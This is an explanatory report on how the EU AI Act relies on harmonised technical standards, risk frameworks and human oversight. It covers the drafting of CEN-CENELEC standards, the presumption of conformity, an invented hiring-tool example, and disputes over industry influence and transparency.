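# Technical standards, risk management frameworks and human oversight as instruments of AI safety

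## Standards, risk frameworks and human oversight: the basic notions

Technical standards, risk management frameworks and human oversight are used to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Laws on AI tend to state their safety goals broadly, for example that risk must be acceptable or that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. These goals are too vague for an engineer to build to or an inspector to check. A technical standard turns such goals into specific requirements for developers that an outsider can verify. A risk management framework is a structured set of steps or outcomes for finding, judging, reducing and monitoring risks, and some of these frameworks are also standards. Nearly all standards and frameworks leave part of the work to a human overseer, who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong.

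Much of the current activity centres on the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act applies its full set of safety requirements only to high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, in credit scoring and as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Most of these requirements do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

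### What a standard is, and what it is not

*Directives, Part 2* from ISO/IEC (2021) describes a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A software company's published testing method, however good, therefore becomes a standard only when a recognised body adopts it. The EU's legal definition, in *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), adds that compliance is not compulsory. Printer makers, for example, follow ISO 216, the standard that defines A4 paper, because paper makers do.

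Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding by referring to it. For example, a hospital might refuse to buy software from any supplier that does not follow a particular standard. The EU mostly keeps standards voluntary but gives a legal benefit to those who follow them. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that supports a particular EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

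Regulators also publish guidelines that explain how they interpret a law. In May 2026 the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that ignores the guidelines still takes a risk, because they are also meant to help the authorities that will inspect it.

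A code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps companies meet their legal obligations. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, the kind that powers chatbots. According to the European Commission, codes and harmonised standards are similar practical tools, but only the standards bring a presumption of conformity.

The last instrument is company policy, which a company writes for itself and can usually change on its own. Codes and policies are often linked. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code for general-purpose models commits a developer to assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to state in its own safety and security framework who holds each one.

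### "Shall" and "should"

Standards writers give a few verbs fixed meanings. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that a user has to meet to claim conformity with the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission and "can" states a possibility. Drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a country's laws or the laws of nature. The AI Act also uses "shall" throughout, but there it imposes a legal obligation, whereas in a standard it applies only to those who want to claim conformity.

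Requirements must be verifiable, so the drafting rules forbid wording such as "sufficiently strong". Drafters must also specify performance rather than design wherever possible. In the manual's example of a table, a design requirement would call for four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set the stability and strength tests that the table must pass.

AI makes both rules hard to follow. A clause demanding "adequately trained" reviewers would not be verifiable, and many properties of an AI system have no settled test that could replace such wording. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They conclude that general AI standards can prescribe methods, processes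 and forms of evidence, but that standards for each sector must set the thresholds for passing.

The difference between the two verbs also determines what a company can be certified for. A certifier checks an organisation or a product against a list of requirements and attests that it meets them, which is impossible if a document contains only guidance. The American National Standards Institute's *Its crystal clear no certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explains that ISO 26000, on social responsibility, contains no requirements an auditor could use, and that its scope clause treats any claim of certification as a misrepresentation. ISO 31000 is the general international guideline on risk management. The International Accreditation Forum, then the world association of the bodies that approve certifiers, also ruled out accredited certificates for its 2009 edition in *Certification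 to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management* (2017).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation directs its own work on AI. Companies can be certified to it, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. A buyer cannot tell from a number like 42001 or 31000 whether a document sets requirements or only gives guidance. The letters "TR", for technical report, are more informative, because the drafting rules allow neither requirements nor recommendations in a technical report.

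### The bodies that write them

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies. The two organizations develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

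Their European counterparts are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents and 35 in preparation.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that writes its own standards, including IEEE 7000 on addressing ethical concerns during system design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It does not regulate AI companies, but its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is one of the best-known documents in the field. EU law recognises only documents from ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as "international standards", so neither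 IEEE's standards nor NIST's framework qualifies.

### An invented example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a system that ranks job applicants and marks each one "advance" or "reject". In a typical month, 1,000 people apply, and the system marks 200 "advance" and 800 "reject" (all numbers in this example are invented). A recruiter at the chain sees the ranked list, can open any application, and can change any mark before the rejection letters go out.

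The software company is the provider. *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for a personal, non-professional purpose. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU did not change either definition when it amended the Act in July 2026.

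Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, a company can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The last case could apply to a supermarket chain that used a general-purpose chatbot instead of the specialist product to rank its applicants.

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Here the recruiter has that task. A colleague who happens to notice an odd ranking is helpful but has no oversight role. Oversight also requires work from two companies: the provider, which has to build a system that someone can oversee, and the deployer, which has to find the overseer and give that person the time.

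The example falls well within the high-risk category. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment, and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, includes tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. The recruiter's presence does not remove the system from this category. According to another law firm's reading, DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a hiring system may be high-risk even where a human formally decides, if its output heavily influences who advances.

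Risk, in the AI Act, combines the probability that a harm occurs with the severity of that harm. If 40 of the 800 rejected applicants deserved to advance, the probability that a given rejection was a mistake is one in twenty, and the harm is a lost chance at a job. The system might also discriminate, for example by marking people down for career gaps and so rejecting mothers more often than other applicants. The probability of such a flaw is hard to estimate in advance, but if it exists, it disadvantages the same group every month, and at every other employer that bought the software. The Act's definition leaves open how to weigh a frequent, moderate harm against a less likely and graver one.

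The system can also make the opposite error and advance someone unsuitable, such as a forklift driver without a licence, but an interviewer then has a chance to notice. When an applicant is wrongly rejected, usually no one looks at the file again, so the errors that hurt applicants most are also the least likely to be discovered. The European Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring difficult to establish.

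### From legal goal to audit

A requirement can apply to a product, a process, an organisation or a person's task. JTC 21's draft standard on logging applies to a product, since it deals with the records an AI system keeps. Another JTC 21 draft, prEN 18228, applies to the process of risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation. EN 18274, published in 2026, applies to a person's task because it covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. A rule that the recruiter must read the full application before confirming a "reject" would also apply to a person's task. Evidence about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. The software company could hold a valid certificate for its management system while its product kept rejecting the wrong people.

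The steps from law to inspection are much the same whatever the object. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a requirement that exists only in law remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks that people can carry out and audit. An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence and judging it against stated criteria. For the oversight of the applicant-ranking system, the steps might be as follows.

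| Link | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Legal goal | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. |
| Standard | An invented clause: "The interface shall let the overseer see the main factors behind each mark, change the mark and record a reason." |
| Measure | The software company builds that screen, and the supermarket chain gives a recruiter the job of using it. |
| Evidence | Test reports on the screen; logs of every mark, every change and every reason. |
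| Audit | An independent auditor samples the reports and logs and compares them with the clause. |

Every step can be carried out correctly without achieving the goal. Suppose that, according to the logs, the recruiter opened all 800 rejected applications in a month and changed two marks, giving a reason each time. The auditor tries the screen, finds that it works, and records that the system meets the clause. Thirty-eight people who deserved an interview still received rejection letters, and the clause did not require anyone to check for such mistakes.

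## How a legal safety goal becomes a technical standard

The clause about the recruiter's screen is invented, but EU law sets out how a real one would reach the software company. The process starts with an essential requirement, which is a result the law requires a product to achieve without specifying the technical means. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article specifies which buttons the software company must put on the screen or how many wrongful rejections are too many.

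EU law has long worked this way for toys, lifts and many other products, leaving the technical means to the standards bodies.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission starts the process by issuing a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements the standards must cover and sets a deadline. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is the current request for high-risk AI. It replaced a request of May 2023, written while the Act was still a proposal. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, but they accepted the first one and were already working on the standards when the second arrived.

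The request covers ten areas. The table lists each area with the article it supports and its status on 21 October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline of the Act.

| Area | Article of the Act | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management system | 9 | In development (prEN 18228) |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | In development |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 | In development |
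| Transparency and information for users | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development (prEN 18229-3) |
| Accuracy | 15 | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| Quality management for providers, including monitoring after sale | 17 | Published as EN 18286 and cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

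Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told the standards bodies to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

An annex to the request requires the standards in all ten areas to contain technical specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance with the Act. "Where applicable", they must also include methods for verification, validation and testing, objectively verifiable criteria, and workable methods for assessing compliance. ISO and IEC already ask their drafters for verifiable requirements, but the Commission makes verifiability a condition of legal recognition. Drafters can still rely on the words "where applicable" to omit these elements when no settled test exists.

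The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. An AI standard can therefore meet this requirement while leaving out the newest ways of testing a system.

The Commission accepts that general standards cannot deal with every purpose an AI system might serve. It asks that they cover at least a range of technical solutions for providers to choose from, if possible with guidance on choosing. The software company should therefore expect several options for its screen rather than one prescribed design.

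The request's section on human oversight has only two sentences, in which the Commission asks for specifications that cover everything in Article 14. In the much longer section on accuracy, the Commission defines the term, asks for specifications that make providers select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics, and calls for metrics for particular kinds of system where these are justified. The general part of the annex refers to the oversight section for requirements on sector-specific rules, but that section contains none. JTC 21 therefore had to work out for itself how overseeing a hiring tool should differ from overseeing one that reads X-rays. The request also does not specify whether anyone must measure how many errors the overseer catches.

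### Drafting, enquiry and vote

The experts who write the drafts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission, several EU officials attend the meetings as counsellors. They do not draft, but they can point out early when a text departs from the Act.

The drafters may start from an international standard if it is compatible with the Act's definitions and aims. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management, but the Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's requirements, so JTC 21 wrote a new document.

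A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies circulate it in their countries, collect comments and vote. Slovenia's standards institute, for example, issued the enquiry draft of EN 18286 under its own cover and number (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). JTC 21 then revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote. Once they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC's members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

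### Annex ZA, citation and the presumption

Every harmonised standard for the Act must contain an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's articles. It is called Annex Z in the Commission's request and Annex ZA in the enquiry draft of EN 18286. For a provider, this annex may be the most important part of the standard, because it defines the scope of the legal benefit.

Suppose a future oversight standard contained the invented clause about the recruiter's screen, which lets the overseer change a mark. Annex ZA might match this clause to the passage of Article 14 on overriding a system's output, but match no clause to the passage on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A provider that followed the standard would then have a presumption of conformity for the first passage, but would have to show by other means that it complied with the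 second.

The Commission's request limits what drafters can claim a standard covers. Drafters must separate the clauses that are necessary for legal compliance from those that are not, and list any relevant requirements that the standard omits or covers only in part. If a clause only refers to another standard, they cannot claim that it covers the legal requirements addressed by that other standard. Where the standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

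After publication, the Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A provider that follows an approved standard before it is cited may well build a better product, but it does not gain the presumption.

For some products, citation also affects whether the manufacturer needs an outside inspector. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards that cover all of the Act's essential requirements, or else common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that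 the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If the standards leave a gap that no common specification fills, the manufacturer cannot assess its own product under these laws.

### Why the standards are late

The first request, of May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. In September 2024 they told the Commission of significant delays, and they missed the deadline. The second request, dated 23 June 2025, moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It also gave them two months to submit an updated work programme, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the standards were due. Probably no one involved thought the date realistic, and CEN and CENELEC missed it too.

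In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote. The boards had postponed other new AI projects a few weeks earlier, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

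Skipping the vote saves time, but CEN and CENELEC said that in such cases they would leave the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard. A national body might, for example, approve a draft while pointing out that one of its tests does not work. CEN and CENELEC could then publish the draft with the faulty test, and providers could gain a presumption of conformity from it unless the Commission noticed the problem and refused or limited the citation. The procedure has also drawn outside criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

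The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Three weeks into that quarter, only the quality management standard had appeared. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if drafts are still unfinished then.

By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for AI inside regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council blame the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and they tell the Commission to have standards, common specifications or guidance ready in good time.

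Each month of postponement adds to the number of systems that may never have to meet the standards. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the rules start can generally keep selling copies of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The invented software company could sell its ranking system to a first customer in November 2027 and to other employers for years afterwards.

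### The first standard to arrive

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard so far to have completed the whole process. Its public enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the national bodies approved the text in June 2026. They seem not to have used the shortcut, because CEN's catalogue entry records the "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June.

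CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and its citation took effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The process took nearly three and a half years from the first request to the citation, of which the Commission's assessment took at most about three months.

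EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, the subject of Article 17, so following it gives the software company no presumption that its ranking system is accurate or that a recruiter can oversee it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that the standard "changes everything".

Even for Article 17, the presumption of conformity is not certain. The presumption comes from Article 40(1), which for high-risk systems refers to the essential requirements, whereas Article 17 is in the next section of the Act, among the obligations of providers. The July 2026 amendment left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a sentence to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption of conformity with both sections, which suggests that the legislature assumes Article 17 is covered. Smith wrote more cautiously, while EN 18286 was still a draft, that it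 would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Court of Justice may have to settle the question, but it has little practical effect until the duty starts to apply in December 2027.

### Other legal effects: a defence in Texas, an obligation in China

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives technical documents legal weight through a defence in court rather than a presumption. Its prohibitions include developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised risk management framework.

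A European provider has its presumption of conformity from the day it puts the product on the market, whereas a Texas company needs its defence only once the state's attorney general, who enforces the act, has brought a case. The two sides may then argue about what "substantially complies" means, since NIST's framework is not a list of tests to pass. The Texas law is also narrower. It requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove, so a ranking system that unintentionally marked down mothers for career gaps would probably not break it.

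Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, offered a similar defence and named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect, leaving the defence untested.

In China, a standard can itself be legally binding. The country's Standardization Law distinguishes recommended national standards, which companies are free to ignore, from mandatory ones, and it bans making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory standard. Most Chinese AI standards are recommended, but a mandatory one on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, has applied since September 2025. It even sets the minimum size of the label on an image.

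Under the Chinese model, departing from the standard is itself a breach, so a company cannot argue that it reached the same goal by a better method. A European provider can make that argument but must assemble the proof itself. If doing so costs a small company far more than following the standard, a voluntary standard works in practice much like a mandatory one.

### When a system follows the standard and still does harm

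Suppose that by 2028 the Official Journal has cited standards for all ten areas and the software company follows them all. The system still rejects 38 deserving applicants a month, most of them mothers with career gaps (these details are also invented). The presumption of conformity applies only to the essential requirements that the standards cover, not to whether the product is harmless or how the supermarket chain uses it.

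The European Commission has sometimes described the effect in stronger terms. In a reply that the European Ombudsman reproduced, it wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the law. The presumption is automatic in that nobody has to apply for it, but public authorities can still rebut it, as the Commission acknowledges.

The authority is usually a national market surveillance authority, a body that inspects products on sale. If the same company or group had built both the ranking system and its underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would generally take over, under the rules that the European Parliament and Council revised in July 2026.

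An inspector would probably start by checking whether the company followed the standards, since a missing test report is easier to prove than a flawed product. If the paperwork is in order, the authority still has to show that the system fails an essential requirement. It could ask experienced recruiters to reread a sample of rejected applications without seeing the system's scores. It could then compare the system's error rates for mothers and for other applicants.

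Even good evidence of this kind might not be enough. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, which is why a standard was needed. A company that followed the standard can answer that it chose, declared and tested its accuracy level as prescribed, and the authority then has to explain why that level was inappropriate.

Article 82 of the Act allows the authority to act without first rebutting the presumption. If a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to take appropriate measures against the risk. A software company that follows the standard may therefore avoid a finding that it broke the law but still be ordered to fix the product.

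The standard itself may be flawed, for example because its tests never compare results for parents with results for other applicants. A member state or the European Parliament can object under the EU's standardisation regulation, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. This is slower than acting against one company, but it affects every provider that relied on the same clause.

A rejected applicant has no part in that procedure. She can complain to the market surveillance authority or sue the supermarket chain under the law on equal treatment at work. If she sues and establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The software company's presumption of conformity under the AI Act is not a defence to that claim.

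The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite. EU law presumed that stone made to a harmonised standard was fit for use. The Court held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding under ordinary sales law whether the stone was fit for its purpose. The ruling concerned an older law on construction products, and no court has yet applied its reasoning to the high-risk rules of the AI Act.

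## Who writes the standards, and whether they should settle questions of rights

In *James Elliott Construction* the Court of Justice also held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, although private organisations write them. Few people object to this when the standards cover crushed stone, as they did in that case. But the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to two French academics cited in *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

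Critics argue that the EU has handed public choices to private organisations. They say that a standard for AI has to settle questions of value, such as how much unfairness is tolerable, yet the people who write it are unelected and work mostly for companies and consultancies. Outsiders, they add, must buy the finished text and have few ways to contest it. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of this argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and predicted that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies.

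### Whether a standard has to decide what is fair

The ranking system shows how a question of value can look like a technical setting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 monthly applicants are mothers returning from a career break. Of these mothers, 60 deserve to advance, as do 180 of the other 800 applicants. The system advances 200 deserving applicants and wrongly rejects the other 40. The software company can tune it to advance the same share of each group, or to wrongly reject the same share of deserving applicants in each group.

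| | Same share advanced | Same error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mothers advanced | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Others advanced | 160 of 800 (20%) | 150 of 800 (19%) |
| Deserving mothers rejected | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Deserving others rejected | 20 of 180 (11%) | 30 of 180 (17%) |

Both versions make 40 mistakes, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. If equal shares of each group advance, the system turns away a third of the deserving mothers but only a ninth of the other deserving applicants. If the error rates are equal instead, mothers advance more often than everyone else, which some of the other 800 may call favouritism. Someone has to decide what the company owes each group, because testing the software cannot settle that question.

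The drafters of a standard can avoid that decision by requiring the provider to choose a measure, test the system against it and document the result. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The planned standard on bias seems to follow this pattern. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it would contain requirements for managing bias, forms and examples of bias, and ways to assess it. That outline is a single sentence, so the full draft may well set limits on bias too.

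If it does not, the software company will choose between the two columns itself. In that case, the critics are wrong that standards must settle such questions, but their conclusion becomes stronger, because a company is a narrower group than a committee and has more to gain from the answer.

Drafters can also make a value choice through a definition. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, as the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains. One expert who worked on both the international and the European standards told the campaign group that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. A reader with no interest in rights law could easily mistake the definition for routine terminology.

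### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added a few whom others had named in posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 per cent, from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

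The list may over-represent consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, because they, unlike civil servants, gain from advertising a seat on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete but sees no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership.

The European Commission has changed its account of who the experts are. In January 2025 it said that more than 200 were registered and acknowledged that most still came from industry. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It relied on a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent its members in March 2025. The results are on an online platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave the Ombudsman neither a breakdown nor a response rate.

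The membership may have shifted between the two counts, but the label "independents" could account for the whole difference. If all 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample had called themselves independent, industry's share would have fallen from 55 to 38 per cent. Consultants need not disclose which clients pay them, so it is impossible to tell from either count whose interests they represent. It is fairly safe to conclude that companies are the largest single group and civil society a small one, but it is uncertain whether companies hold an outright majority.

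### How national delegations work

A headcount of JTC 21's experts is an imperfect measure of power, because the national standards bodies vote on the drafts. Each body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on a national position, which its delegation must defend at the European level. But in the working groups that draft the text, experts speak for themselves and their employers.

Companies usually join a national body by paying a membership fee, and a company with offices in several countries can join more than one. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. This anecdote is hard to check. The few membership lists that national bodies publish are better evidence, and they include proportionally fewer civil society members than JTC 21 itself does. In France,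 more than half the AI committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, industry held 30 of the 52 seats.

Membership figures also overstate how many people do the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the drafts and at most five write them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must follow the agreed national position but can influence how the committee reaches it.

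The large companies have not always prevailed. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to be the Act's quality management standard. They lost after a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year. According to ETUC, the national bodies still agreed in 2025 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard for general use, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions.

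### What consumer groups and trade unions can do

EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, a right to take part in standardisation. They receive EU grants but have no vote. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

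The grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, according to the European Commission, and must cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation found that EU money covers most of what it costs these organisations to take part. But ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that merging all the feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job, and an expert from another non-profit had waited nine months for access to documents. The volume of work is large for all participants. The committee draft on risk management alone drew more than 1,300 comments, and JTC 21 issued a paper on managing the stress of heavy workloads.

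ANEC has also tried to gain influence in the national mirror committees, which hold the votes. In early 2025, it used money from a private fund to set up a task force to train consumer professionals for these committees, ETUC reported. The task force had nine members from eight countries, while CEN and CENELEC have members in 34.

It is hard to tell what this effort changed. CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressing for clear requirements, but names no clause that ANEC altered. To find one, outsiders would have to compare successive drafts, which are confidential.

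### Secrecy, price and the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment

Until 2024 even the finished standards were hard to get without paying. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

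On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it. The Court reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because of its legal effects, and that people must be able to read the law. It found that the public interest in disclosure overrode the commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards, and CEN and CENELEC continue to restrict copying and to sell their documents through their national members.

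The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. It says this duty begins when the Official Journal cites a standard, because an uncited standard gives no presumption of conformity. On that reading, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026. The duty does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of participants, which the Commission says it must withhold to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

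The public has a right to read a standard only once the text is final. Before that, outsiders can comment only during the public enquiry, and under the accelerated procedure their comments may not be addressed until the next edition.

In April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court has not ruled on whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and participant lists. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of one working group and the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, officials answered that they did not receive the minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. The minutes are on CEN and CENELEC's platform, which several Commission officials can log in to.

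### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws.

The Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a company's engineer can sit on a committee and disclose their employer. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

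The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewing their drafts meaningfully and working to involve civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her decision covers only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her mandate. The Commission is free to decline her suggestions.

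### How much public control there is

Defenders point out that companies know how AI systems behave and how to test them. A committee of lawyers and campaigners would probably write tests that nobody could run. Companies are also the main users of the standards. These are strong reasons to have engineers help write the standards, but they have little bearing on who should choose between the two columns of the table.

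The Commission also has more control than the critics imply. It can refuse to cite a finished standard, and it also intervenes during drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft for the Act and objected, among other things, to the level of detail in the technical requirements. Their checklist covers whether a text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests.

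The review is weakest on the questions that trouble the critics. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in technical content once a draft meets the legal requirements. Articles 9 to 15 do not specify whether to use equal shares or equal error rates, so a draft that allowed either could pass.

Following a standard is also voluntary, although small providers may not be able to afford showing compliance another way. Courts can interpret harmonised standards, but so far they have had almost nothing to interpret on AI.

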